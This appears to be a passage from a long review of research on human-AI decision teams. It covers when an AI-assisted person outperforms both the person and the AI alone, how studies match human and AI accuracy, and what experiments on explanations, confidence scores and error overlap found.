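The augmentation threshold is the value of τ_A above which an assisted person does better than an unaided one. If λ is above one half, this threshold is (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), and if λ is below one half, any AI helps. The automation threshold is the value of τ_A above which the AI alone does better than the assisted person. It solves 2λτ_A(τ₀ + τ_A) = τ_H T. Complementarity is possible only when τ_A is between the two thresholds.

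In the table, τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, so an AI with precision 1 exactly matches the person, and each alone has a loss of 0.500.

| Overlap | AI precision must exceed | AI precision must stay below | Loss with a matched AI, overlap ignored | Loss with a matched AI, overlap understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 2.56 | 0.389 | 0.385 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.444 | 0.429 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.21 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
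| 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 0.80 | no range | no range | 0.511 | 0.474 |

At an overlap of 0.25, an AI with two and a half times the person's precision can still be part of a complementary team. At 0.70, an AI with only 10% more precision is more accurate alone than with the person. No level of AI precision allows a complementary team once the overlap reaches 0.75. The general formula for this point is ½ + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)). At 0.80, a matched AI makes the person's estimates worse, although a person who allowed for the overlap would still improve.

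Whenever there is a range of AI precision that allows a gain, a matched AI lies inside it. As overlap rises towards the limit, the range's two thresholds converge on the person's own precision, so a match is the last point at which a gain remains possible. This model gives researchers who can't measure overlap a more direct reason to match than the other models do. A match doesn't necessarily produce the largest gain, though, and at low overlap a gain is possible without a close match.

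The model also treats human and AI leads differently. If the overlap is below one half, a team can still gain, if only a little, when the human leads by any amount, but when the AI leads, it can gain only up to the automation threshold. This is because the person gives a weak AI little weight, so double-counting does little harm, whereas the stronger the AI is, the higher the score the team has to beat. This result partly agrees with the claim that the sign of the gap matters.

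Amin and colleagues argue that an AI that improves by extracting more from the same sources will keep roughly the same overlap with human knowledge. If so, a system that starts out complementary will eventually cross the automation threshold, unless people get better at allowing for what they and the AI both know. The paper derives this prediction from theory and does not test it on data.

### Where the models agree

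| Model | How the team combines answers | What it must beat | Condition for a gain | Test on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrami and colleagues | Two people follow whoever is more confident | The better person | Weaker member has over 41% of the stronger's sensitivity | Human pairs on a contrast task |
| Steyvers and colleagues | A formula weighs labels and confidence | Two humans and two machines | Strengths are close enough, given three correlations | Noisy photographs, with no advice to people |
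| Donahue and colleagues | A weight for each kind of case | The better party | Covariance exceeds the cost of the gap | None |
| Amin and colleagues | A person counts shared clues twice | The better party | AI precision lies between two thresholds | None |

In all four models, some pairs with unequal accuracy gain from working together, so matched accuracy isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because matched pairs fail to gain if they exchange only their choices, if the weights never vary, or if the person double-counts too much shared information. In the model of Steyvers and colleagues, they also fail to gain if the human and the machine are more correlated with each other than two humans or two machines are.

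The tolerable gap generally shrinks as errors or information overlap. The confidence-sharing model assumes independent noise, but it can be extended to show this. If the noise in the two people's impressions has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total becomes √(2 + 2ρ). For the pair to outperform its stronger member, the weaker one then needs more than √(2 + 2ρ) − 1 of the stronger one's sensitivity. That is 41% at zero correlation, 73% at 0.5 and 100% when the noise is identical. The exception is when the judgments are combined by a formula that can subtract shared noise, as in the model of Steyvers and colleagues.

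Researchers can't use a value for overlap from one model directly in another. The covariance that Donahue and colleagues use also depends on where the team places its reliance, while λ and ρ do not. λ and ρ are more closely related to each other. When the person and the AI are equally precise, λ equals ρ, the correlation between their errors, but when the AI is more precise, ρ is larger than λ.

The numerical limits are less certain than the direction of these effects. The 41% threshold comes from pairs of people judging contrast, and the image data came from a formula that no participant saw. Neither test involved a person deciding whether to accept an AI's advice, which most studies with matched accuracy examine.

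## How researchers make human and AI accuracy match

Researchers can narrow the gap between human and AI accuracy by changing the task, the items, the AI or the people. Each change also alters something else that affects the result, such as how much human and AI errors overlap or how much people trust the AI's advice.

### Choosing tasks and items

One method is to choose tasks on which people and the AI already have similar accuracy. Researchers ask a small group to do several candidate tasks unaided, run the AI on the same items and keep the tasks with the smallest gaps. The gap can vary widely between tasks. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people an AI that was 73% accurate on each of three tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues report that unaided people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews and 81% at classifying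 birds. On the third task, which used satellite images, they scored about 90%. The gap therefore ranged from an 18-point lead for the AI to a lead of about 17 points for people.

A human-AI team can have little to gain even when the accuracy gap between the person and the AI is small. According to Bansal and colleagues, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) looked for a smaller gap than in earlier work on deceptive reviews, where people had scored 51% and the AI 87%. On their own task, guessing people's income category, people scored 65% and the AI 75%. But Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues point out in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) that the people and the AI made largely the same kinds of mistakes, which limited the value of showing the AI's confidence.

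Pilot studies can also make human and AI accuracy look closer than they are. If researchers pilot ten tasks and keep the one with the smallest accuracy gap, that gap is probably small partly by luck and will tend to widen when new participants do the task.

Researchers can match human and AI accuracy within a single task by sampling items. They run the AI on a large test set, separate the items it got right from those it got wrong, and draw from both groups until the share of right answers reaches a target. Bansal and colleagues did this for beer and book reviews. In their pilots, unaided people were 87% accurate on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews, so they picked fifty unambiguous reviews of each kind on which the AI was 84% accurate, with equal rates of false positives and false negatives.

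This kind of sampling changes how often people see the AI fail. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 reviews right. A fifty-item sample on which it scores 84% contains 42 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so errors are more than three times as common in the sample as in ordinary use. If the AI tends to fail on items that people also find hard, including more of those items will lower the human score too.

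Something like this may have happened with the beer reviews. Unaided participants averaged 87% in the pilot, three points above the AI, but 82% on the final fifty reviews, two points below it. A different set of recruits could also explain the drop. Anyone who used the pilot figure as the human score would have wrongly treated the humans as more accurate than the AI when applying the sign claim to this study.

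Sampling could also make the AI's confidence scores misleading, because researchers usually calibrate those scores on ordinary items. In this case the scores stayed informative, since the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was most confident and on 18 of the other 25.

Researchers can also add out-of-distribution items, which are unlike the AI's training data. An AI usually does worse on these, which narrows any lead it has over humans, but its confidence may also become less reliable. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, used both in-distribution and out-of-distribution items. They claimed only that their tasks "somewhat satisfy" the condition of comparable performance, and they saw the varied gaps between human and AI performance as an advantage.

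### Weakening or scripting the AI

Researchers can lower the AI's accuracy by using a weaker model, either an older design or one with less training. Steyvers and colleagues trained each of their five image networks to four different degrees to vary accuracy. A badly trained model may fail on items that people find easy, whereas an advanced model with the same accuracy on a harder task may fail where people fail too. People can correct the first kind of error more easily, so the badly trained model leaves more room for improvement.

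Withholding inputs from the AI has a more predictable effect, because its new errors fall on the items where the missing input matters. In the example from Hemmer and colleagues, the AI reads a scan without the patient's history, so a radiologist who has the history is well placed to catch the resulting errors. This can be realistic, since many hospital programs have no access to patient records. But if the AI would normally have the input, the researchers created the human's advantage by removing it.

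Researchers have the most control when they script the AI, writing some or all of its answers themselves. They can then decide how often it is wrong and on which items. Scripting is common. Of the 370 effect sizes that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, 65 came from "Wizard of Oz" systems, in which researchers simulate the AI.

Inkpen and colleagues used scripting to give three simulated AIs the same accuracy but different types of error. Their participants were volunteers on Stall Catchers, an online game in which people watch clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and judge whether the blood is flowing or stalled. The volunteers completed 150 trials, first unaided and then with advice. The AIs differed in how often they missed a stall and how often they raised a false alarm by reporting one that wasn't there. For example, an AI that is wrong on 20 clips in 100 could miss 15 stalls and raise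 5 false alarms, or miss 5 and raise 15. The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels, so they found false alarms easier to reject. Their accuracy improved when the AI made fewer misses and more false alarms. Two research groups could therefore report the same match between human and AI accuracy on the same task and get different results only because they scripted different mistakes.

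The type of error also affects trust. Inkpen and colleagues describe an experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues with two versions of a scheduling assistant, both 50% accurate. One version avoided false positives and the other avoided false negatives, and this difference could change how accurate people thought the assistant was and how willingly they accepted it.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, scripted only part of the advice. Participants predicted whether students would pass a course, with help from a simple statistical model. On 28 of the 36 test items, they saw the model's real prediction. On the other eight, the researchers reversed a correct prediction. They did this to measure how strongly people stick to an AI's suggestion, not to match human and AI accuracy, but the eight reversals lowered the accuracy of the advice from about 81% to 58.3%.

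The planted errors were also easier to catch than the AI's own errors. People rejected 48% of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds per item and 67% when they had 25 seconds. On the unaltered items, they rejected about 10% of the AI's answers. Seven of those 28 answers were wrong, so even if every rejection was correct, people caught no more than about 40% of the AI's own errors. A team may therefore do worse with an AI's own errors than with planted ones.

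Rastogi and colleagues kept the number of reversals small because they worried that people who saw many apparent mistakes would stop trusting the AI. They had already built up that trust by telling participants that the AI was 85% accurate and choosing practice items on which it was. They did this deliberately because they were studying excessive reliance. In a matched study, the same mismatch would be a flaw, because people would trust an AI that was 58% accurate as much as they had learned to trust one that was 85% accurate.

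### Raising the human score

If the AI is more accurate, researchers can instead try to raise human accuracy, most easily by screening participants. Bansal and colleagues required people to label four of six practice reviews correctly, and 84% of recruits passed both this test and a later check for careless work. For a harder task, law-school admission questions, recruits had to answer two screening questions correctly, and only 35% passed. The AI answered 65% of the study's 20 questions correctly, close to the 67% that people had averaged in a pilot. Screening removes people who guess, but the match then holds only for the kind of person who passes.

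Training raises the accuracy of people already in the study. Rastogi and colleagues gave participants 15 practice items, with the right answer shown after each, and bar charts of how outcomes varied with each student characteristic. They removed the charts for the test. This kind of training may make people's errors more correlated with the AI's, because the charts show much the same patterns that the model learned from the data. Consistent with this, participants rarely disagreed with the AI on unaltered items, which suggested to the researchers that participants had no extra knowledge to offer there. Giving people information that the AI lacks should raise their accuracy while making them less likely to err where the AI does.

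Experts are usually more accurate than paid online volunteers, but they may also treat advice differently. Inkpen and colleagues cite a study by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received advice on chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some doctors were told it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as AI advice, but physicians with less expertise in the task did not. Replacing novices with radiologists to close an accuracy gap may therefore also replace people who accept too much advice with people who reject too much.

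### The objection that a weakened AI manufactures the gain

One objection to matching accuracy is that researchers can produce complementarity on demand by limiting the AI to human-level accuracy. Suppose the best available AI scores 90% on a task and people score 70%. The researchers use a weaker AI that also scores 70%, and the team scores 78%. The team beats both the people and the weaker AI by eight points, but it scores 12 points lower than the best AI, which the researchers could have used instead.

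The table uses disagreements between people and the AI to calculate what would happen if the same people worked with the better AI. It assumes that errors are independent in both cases and that people keep the same discernment.

| | With the weakened AI | With the best AI |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 70% | 70% |
| AI alone | 70% | 90% |
| Disagreement rate | 42% | 34% |
| Required discernment | 50% | 79% |
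| Actual discernment | 69% | 69% |
| Team | 78% | 86.5% |
| Team minus better party | +8 | −3.5 |

The team is 8.5 points more accurate with the better AI, but it falls short of that AI alone, so it is no longer complementary. In this case the researchers produced a joint gain by using a weaker AI, which made the team less accurate. The objection is decisive for anyone deciding what to use at work, unless cost, privacy or a legal rule prevents them from using the better AI.

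Matching accuracy is less damaging to research on how people use advice. The participants in the invented study did reach the right answer in 69% of disagreements. The researchers made the baseline artificially low, at 50%, but a low baseline is useful because it lets them tell good judgement from mere compliance.

Suppose an explanation makes people ten percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answer when they disagree with it, whether or not the AI is right. The explanation doesn't help them tell which answers to trust, but it can still raise the team's accuracy. That accuracy is r + ac + (1 − a)b, where r is the share of cases both get right, c is the share only the AI gets right, b is the share only the person gets right, and a is the share of disagreements in which people accept the AI's answer. Raising a by ten points changes accuracy by one tenth of c − b, which is the AI's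 lead. If people score 55% and the AI 85%, team accuracy rises by three points and the explanation looks like a success. If they score 70% and 72%, it rises by only 0.2 points. Matching human and AI accuracy therefore makes it easier to tell whether an explanation helps people judge the AI's answers or only persuades them to accept more of them.

Bansal and colleagues matched human and AI accuracy because, in the earlier studies they reviewed, explanations had improved team accuracy but the AI alone would have done better. Matching also let them pay people for good judgement. Participants who labelled reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying an AI that scored 84%. The researchers reasoned that a team is most easily seen to outperform both the person and the AI when the two are similarly accurate. If explanations add nothing then, a gain will be even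 harder to show when one is much more accurate than the other.

That argument is stronger when an explanation fails to help a matched team, because there is then little reason to expect it to produce complementarity with a much stronger AI. Success with a matched team is weaker evidence, because nobody yet knows whether the same explanation would help enough to raise a team's accuracy above 79%.

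Researchers cannot always produce complementarity, even when they control the AI's answers. In the meta-analysis, teams with simulated AIs scored, on average, slightly below the better of the human alone and the AI alone, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest gain. Not all of those studies tried to match human and AI accuracy.

### Unequal individuals and improving models

A group whose average accuracy matches the AI's can include people of different skill, and these differences also affect how they respond to advice. Among the volunteers Inkpen and colleagues studied, novices improved with advice but remained less accurate than the AI. Highly proficient volunteers could generally tell when to follow the AI, and they typically held steady or improved. Those in the middle, whose individual accuracy roughly matched the AI's, varied most in whether the advice helped or hurt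 them.

With a scripted AI, researchers could match each person separately by measuring their unaided accuracy first and then setting the AI's error rate to match. The first test would need to be long. On fifty items, someone whose true accuracy is 70% has about a one in three chance of scoring more than six percentage points too high or too low, so a short test would give many people an AI that did not match their true accuracy.

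A match in accuracy also goes out of date as AI improves. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, human test-takers averaged about 60% in 2025. OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and by February 2026 a system had scored 72.9%. People and systems took the test under different conditions, so these figures can't show exactly when the two were level. Taken at face value, they show AI going from 57 points behind people to 13 points ahead in about nine months, which is less time than many studies take to get from pilot to publication.

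The claim that people and AI are about equally good at a task goes out of date as newer models replace the one tested. This doesn't undermine comparisons made within a study, such as one interface against another, because researchers can keep the old model and rerun the experiment. People also change as they gain practice with the task and with the AI. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* notes that it is not well understood how stable joint gains are as systems are updated and people learn.

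### Objections to a yes-or-no measure

The same paper objects more broadly to how researchers define complementarity. The formal measure is 1 for a complementary team and 0 for any other, so a negligible gain counts the same as a large one. A team whose members both perform very poorly still scores 1 if it does slightly better than either does alone. An average over a whole dataset can also hide a group of patients for whom the team does worse. No team can beat an AI that makes no errors, so the measure is 0 even if the person sensibly defers to it every time.

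The measure also leaves out cost. The paper proposes taking the gross gain, which is the better party's loss minus the team's, and subtracting the cost of the interaction multiplied by a conversion rate, λ. This rate is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that an institution considers worthwhile. In the invented case with the weakened AI, the team avoids eight errors per hundred items. If the interaction takes a minute of staff time per item, the team avoids one error per 12.5 minutes of staff time. A hospital that wanted at least one per ten minutes would consider the gain inefficient, but a training college might accept it.

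The paper argues that complementarity should count as one piece of evidence among several that a way of working is reliable, and that regulators should not make it a target. It concedes that a continuous measure could replace the binary one without affecting this core argument. That seems right, and the size of the gain is more informative than a yes or no, but a continuous measure would not answer the objection about weakened AIs. The formula compares the team only with the AI in the study, so the gross gain in the invented case is eight points, even though the gain over the best available AI is minus 12.

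### What a matched study should report

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of more than 100 papers, called for common frameworks so that studies could build on one another. For matched studies, a few numbers give readers much of what they need.

Researchers need scores for the human, the AI and the team on the same items. Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave out papers that didn't report all three. When participants see different random samples of items, the AI's score varies slightly between samples, so Liu and colleagues compared each team with the AI on exactly the items that team had seen. The checklist in the *Epistemology* paper also includes the cost of the interaction and separate results for relevant subgroups.

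A study should report its AI's score alongside that of the best AI available at the time, tested on the same items, with the model's name and the date. In the invented case, readers would then see at once that the study used an AI that scored 70 when the best one available scored 90.

Researchers should report how many items they started with, which they removed, whether they looked at the AI's answers before choosing, and how accurate the AI was before selection. If they also report the team's accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, readers can partly correct for the selection. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of reviews in general and on 84% of the chosen fifty, and the team is correct on 95% of the items where the AI is right and 60% of those where it is wrong. The team scores about 89% in the study, five points above the AI. With the natural mix of items, it would score about 93%,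 which is below the AI's 95%. This assumes that people would treat the advice the same way if errors were rarer, but they might well become less watchful.

Finally, researchers should report the mean and spread of individual unaided scores, and the number of items each score is based on. Some experiments in the meta-analysis tested people on 500 images and others on as few as 15. With 15 images, a single answer changes the score by almost seven percentage points, so a person and an AI whose scores match may still differ widely in true accuracy.

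## Experiments at matched and unequal accuracy

In a matched experiment, every participant works with an AI of roughly human accuracy, and the researchers vary something else, such as the explanations people see. A difference between groups then shows the effect of the explanations but not of the matching, because every group was matched. To learn the effect of matching, researchers must compare gaps of different sizes between human and AI accuracy. They usually create these gaps by changing the task or the people, which also affects the results in other ways.

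### Explanations from a matched AI

The table gives five of the earlier results on AI explanations that led Bansal and colleagues to use a matched AI. When a paper had several experiments, they chose the one in which the human's and the AI's scores were closest. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how far the team moved from the human's score towards the AI's.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Share of the gap closed |
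|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, one study | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 65% |
| Fake hotel reviews, another study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 61% |
| Income category | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% |
| House prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 | 76% |

Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons why no team scored as well as its AI. When the AI is much more accurate than people, they may get nearly all the same cases wrong as the AI does, and so catch few of its mistakes. How researchers paid people, and whether people could see how confident the AI was, may also have led people to adopt simple habits such as always trusting the AI.

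To reduce the first problem, the experiments used an AI matched to human accuracy. They had 1,626 participants and three tasks: beer reviews, book reviews and law-school admission questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that had most influenced the AI's label or the words favouring each label, in different colours. For admission questions, it was a short written justification. Human experts wrote some of the explanations. An adaptive version explained only the AI's chosen answer when the AI's confidence was high, and added the case for the alternative when it was low.

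Teams were more accurate than both unaided humans and the AI alone on all three tasks and in every condition, including the one without explanations. On beer reviews, teams averaged above the 82% accuracy of unaided participants and the AI's 84%. Explanations did not significantly increase team accuracy. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, because they made people more willing to accept its answer either way. If an AI is right on 84% of items, a one-point gain on those items offsets a loss of about five points on the rest.

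A pilot with 150 people had already suggested the same result. Its participants also complained about explanations that did not seem to fit what the AI had done, so the researchers added the expert-written ones. Those brought no significant gain either, so poor explanations are a less likely reason for the result.

The comparison between explanations is sound, since the groups worked on the same tasks with the same matched AI. It is harder to attribute the joint gain to matched accuracy, because no group in these experiments worked with an AI much more accurate than its members. The earlier experiments had a different accuracy gap, but they also used different tasks and participants, and those differences might partly explain the gain.

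### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, kept the AI's accuracy fixed and varied how well its confidence indicated whether its answer was correct. Their 110 participants watched three-second animations of falling dots in four colours and judged which colour was most common. Each animation had 150 dots of that colour and 100 of each of the others. Participants answered, rated their confidence, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their answer. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 trials.

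The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five AIs. Four of the AIs were 66% accurate and differed only in what Li and Steyvers call metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, known as AUC. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means they separate them perfectly.

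They also derived how accurate a person should be with such an AI. In the simplest version, the person has the same chance H of being right on every item and follows the AI only when its confidence makes it more likely than that to be right. Let d be the distance between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations (on a log-odds scale). The person's final accuracy is then

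T = H[AΦ(k) + (1 − A)Φ(k + d)] + A[1 − Φ(k)]

where k = (logit H − logit A)/d − d/2, logit is the logarithm of the odds, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Φ(k) is the share of the AI's right answers that come with too little confidence to persuade the person, and Φ(k + d) is the same share for its wrong answers. On all those items people rely on themselves, and on the rest they follow the AI. An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a d of about 1.0, and an AUC of 0.99 to about 3.3.

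The last column below applies this formula to each group's average unaided score.

| AUC of the AI (66% accurate) | People before advice | People after advice | After advice minus better party | Predicted score after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 57% | 67% | +1 | 66% |
| 0.76 | 55% | 69% | +3 | 71% |
| 0.89 | 53% | 73% | +7 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 53% | 78% | +12 | 82% |

People performed about as well as the AI when its confidence scores were useless (the one-point difference is well within chance for a group of about 22). When the confidence scores were nearly perfect, people outperformed the AI by twelve points. Since the groups differed only in the AI they were given, the more informative confidence scores caused the improvement.

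Li and Steyvers compared each person's final score with the higher of that person's own first score and the AI's. The final score's margin over that higher score was about ten points larger at an AUC of 0.99 than at 0.50, so the effect also doesn't come from weak participants copying the AI while strong ones ignored it.

These groups weren't closely matched, as the AI led by 9 to 13 points. The group with the best confidence scores gained 12 points even though its AI was 13 points ahead, whereas the sign claim, read literally, predicts a loss for every group. But it is unusual for an AI to signal its own mistakes almost every time, and people had 100 rounds of feedback to learn to read the signal. Users of a real product may not have such a reliable signal or as much practice with it.

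Outside the laboratory, more accurate models also tend to have more informative confidence. Li and Steyvers tested 102 variants of open language models on a reading test and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and the informativeness of confidence. A researcher who picks a weaker real model to match human accuracy may therefore get one whose confidence is less useful to people, which would reduce the gain that matching was meant to allow.

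### Errors on different items

Knowing that the AI is unsure helps only if the person can supply a better answer. In the income-guessing task used by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, people often could not, because they shared most of the AI's mistakes, as Inkpen and colleagues noted. This overlap was found only after the experiment, and nobody had varied it.

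Hemmer and colleagues compared two AIs that were equally accurate on the test images but made different errors. They used the distorted photographs that Steyvers and colleagues had collected, with 16 possible labels, and trained two versions of the same image network. The ordinary version learned from the correct labels alone. For the "complementary" version, each training image also had a label given by a person, which encouraged the network to concentrate on images that people get wrong. The researchers then picked 15 test images on which each network made four errors, none in common. One group of 76 people worked with the ordinary network and another of 68 with the complementary one. Everyone answered first, saw the network's label without a confidence score, and then gave a final answer.

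In the table, the two discernment figures and the shares of cases where only the person or only the network was right are calculated from the published results. The calculation treats every final answer as a choice between the person's label and the network's.

| | Ordinary AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Only the human right | 6.4% | 24.8% |
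| Only the AI right | 9.7% | 27.6% |
| Required discernment | 60% | 53% |
| Actual discernment | 72% | 76% |
| Team | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| Team minus AI | +2 | +12 |

The accuracy gap was about three points in both groups, but the gain was six times as large with the complementary AI. Most of that difference came from the disagreement rate, which rose from 16% to 52% and gave people many more useful choices between the two answers. They were only slightly better at choosing correctly.

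Hemmer and colleagues put more weight on people's behaviour. They report that, on items the human got right and the AI got wrong, teams realised 89% of the available gain from the human's knowledge with the complementary AI, against 58% with the ordinary one. On items where only the AI was right, people seem to have done worse with the complementary AI, ending up with the right answer about 64% of the time instead of 82%. These last two percentages are rough because the published losses also include a few cases where people abandoned an answer that they and the AI both had right. People seem to have kept their own answers more often in general, which helps when the AI fails on easy images but hurts when it succeeds on hard ones.

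This experiment is a very direct test of whether overlap matters at a fixed level of accuracy, but it is small. The result depends on four errors on 15 images that the researchers picked by hand, and the two networks were equally accurate only on those images. On the full test set, the complementary network was wrong 33.75% of the time, compared with 26.66% for the ordinary one.

In their other experiment, some participants had information that the AI lacked. Participants estimated the prices of 15 houses with help from a model whose inputs were the address, the size and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. One group of 53 saw the same facts, and another group of 48 also saw a photograph of each house. The researchers told everyone that the model had no access to the photographs.

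| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Team's improvement on the AI | $2,985 | $15,071 |

Only the group with photographs beat the AI by a statistically significant margin. The photographs gave people information that the model didn't have, but they also made people more accurate, which narrowed their accuracy gap with the AI from about $88,000 to $37,000. The experiment can't show which of these effects mattered more. It would help to add a third group that received extra facts the model already had, so that people's accuracy improved without any private information.

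The AI was still clearly more accurate in the group that gained, with an average error 19% below that of people who had photographs. This is another case against a literal reading of the sign claim, but it is weaker than it looks because the answers were numerical. As in the earlier example of disease grades, averaging two numerical estimates can beat both without any skill at choosing between them. The significance test also treats the AI's score on these 15 houses as fixed, and the AI might have had a lower error on a different 15.

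### One AI on several tasks

The experiments in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* used an AI that was equally accurate on tasks people find easy and tasks they find hard. The researchers randomly assigned 225 people to one of three tasks (fake hotel reviews, bird photographs or satellite images) and one of three conditions (working alone, with the AI, or with the AI and short notes on where it tends to fail). Each of the nine groups had 25 people, and each person classified 30 items.

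Vaccaro and colleagues also give team scores for two of the tasks. On reviews, the AI alone scored 73% and people alone 55%, a gap of 18 points, and the team scored 69%, four points below the AI. On birds, people alone scored 81% and the AI 73%, a gap of eight points, and the team scored 90%, nine points above people alone.

Assuming that human and AI errors are independent gives a rough estimate of the team's discernment. Both are right on 0.55 × 0.73 = 40.2% of reviews, only the human on 0.55 × 0.27 = 14.9%, and only the AI on 0.45 × 0.73 = 32.9%. Exactly one of them is therefore right on 47.7% of reviews. To match the AI, the team has to choose correctly in 32.9/47.7, or 69%, of those cases. The team's overall accuracy was also 69%, which means it chose correctly in (69 − 40.2)/47.7, or about 60%, of them.

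| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40.2% | 59.1% |
| Only the human right | 14.9% | 21.9% |
| Only the AI right | 32.9% | 13.9% |
| Disagreement rate | 47.7% | 35.7% |
| Required discernment | 69% | 61% |
| Actual discernment | 60% | 86% |

The discernment required differs by only eight percentage points between the tasks, while actual discernment differs by 26. On these numbers, the accuracy gap explains a modest part of the difference in team results. If people had chosen between answers about reviews as well as they did about birds, the team would have scored about 81%, well above the AI alone, despite the 18-point gap. People who can recognise a bird are presumably also good at noticing when the AI has named the wrong one, whereas someone who scores 55% on reviews, close to guessing, has little basis for judging which answer is right when the AI disagrees.

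The result for birds depends heavily on the assumption that people and the AI make errors independently. If both were wrong on five percentage points more of the items than independence implies, discernment for reviews would be 63% and the requirement 74%, which changes little. For birds, however, even perfect discernment would leave the team slightly below 90%. So either the errors on birds overlapped very little, or people sometimes found an answer that neither party had given alone. The scores are also uncertain, because with 25 people and 30 items each, a group average can easily be off by three or four points.

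The researchers assigned people to tasks at random, so the groups doing the review and bird tasks should have been similar. But the tasks differ in many ways besides the accuracy gap, including the kind of material and how visible the AI's mistakes are. The two results also fit both claims about the gap, because in the bird task the gap was smaller and people were more accurate than the AI.

These experiments can establish the effect of the advice, and of the notes about it, within each task. The notes mattered because the researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate but took ten of the 30 items from groups on which it did much worse. Its overall score was 73%, so if it got 18 of the 20 ordinary items right, it got only four of the other ten right. The notes identified these groups. People used them to correct the AI's mistakes, and they also relied on the AI more for items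 without a note. The benefit depended on the task, because a warning helps little if the mistake is already obvious or if the person can't find the right answer anyway.

### One AI and people of different skill

Inkpen and colleagues compared people whose unaided accuracy differed, using the same task and a simulated AI that was always 75% accurate. Their 58 volunteers classified blood vessels in four stages: 20 practice clips alone, 40 test clips alone, 40 practice clips with the AI and 40 test clips with the AI. These stages total 140 clips, although the number of trials given in the abstract is 150. The researchers sorted the volunteers into three groups by their score on the unaided test.

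| | Novices | Middle group | Highly proficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 16 | 33 | 9 |
| Unaided practice | 53% | 68% | 83% |
| Unaided test | 51% | 68% | 88% |
| Test with AI | 67% | 74% | 88% |
| Test with AI minus better party | −8 | −1 | 0 |
| Accepted the AI's right answers | 77% | 77% | 91% |
| Rejected the AI's wrong answers | 36% | 60% | 80% |

No group working with the AI was more accurate on average than the better of the human and the AI alone, not even the middle group, whose unaided accuracy was closest to the AI's. Novices finished eight points behind the AI and the middle group one point behind, mostly because novices' unaided accuracy was further below the AI's. If errors were independent, the two groups had almost the same discernment, 58% for novices and 56% for the middle group, but novices needed 74% to match the AI and the middle group needed only 59%.

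The middle group's varied results seem to count against matching. With the AI's help, 20 of its members improved, 2 stayed level and 11 got worse, while 15 of the 16 novices improved and none got worse. On this reading, a designer who matched an AI to its users' accuracy would be giving it to the people it was most likely to harm.

The contrast between the groups may be due more to the size of the average gain than to how unpredictable people are when they are level with the AI. On a 40-clip test, luck alone moves a typical person's score by about seven points in either direction. If all 33 people had truly improved by exactly six points, the group's average gain, about eight of them would still have appeared to get worse, which isn't far from the eleven who did. Novices gained 16 points on average, so bad luck was seldom enough to hide their improvement.

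Some of the variation seems real, because the result depended on which of the three equally accurate AIs people had. In the middle group, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the version that seldom missed a stall, five points above the AI's own accuracy. With the other two versions, it rose from 66% to 70% and from 68% to 72%, still below the AI's. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so this comparison is stronger evidence of cause than the one between skill groups. But only eight people in the middle group had the version that seldom missed a stall, and across all 58 volunteers the difference between versions was not statistically significant.

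The highly proficient group scored 13 points higher than the AI, so the sign claim predicts a gain. Their score didn't change, which at face value supports the size claim.

The researchers put people in this group because they did well on the unaided test, then used the same test as the baseline. People who got lucky on the test were more likely to be in the group, so the 88% is probably too high. The group scored 83% in the unaided practice round, which played no part in the sorting, and the volunteers as a whole did no better on the unaided test than in practice. Measured from 83%, the group gained five points with the AI. The group had only nine people, so neither comparison is strong evidence. Sorting people by their test scores also inflates the novices' apparent gain, but only slightly, since their two unaided scores are close.

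Researchers can't assign skill at random, so skilled volunteers will differ from novices in other ways, such as how much experience they have and how readily they doubt a machine. Everyone also did the unaided test before the assisted one. Such a comparison shows who gains from a given AI, but not what would happen to the same people if the AI got better or worse.

### The same two parties under different rules

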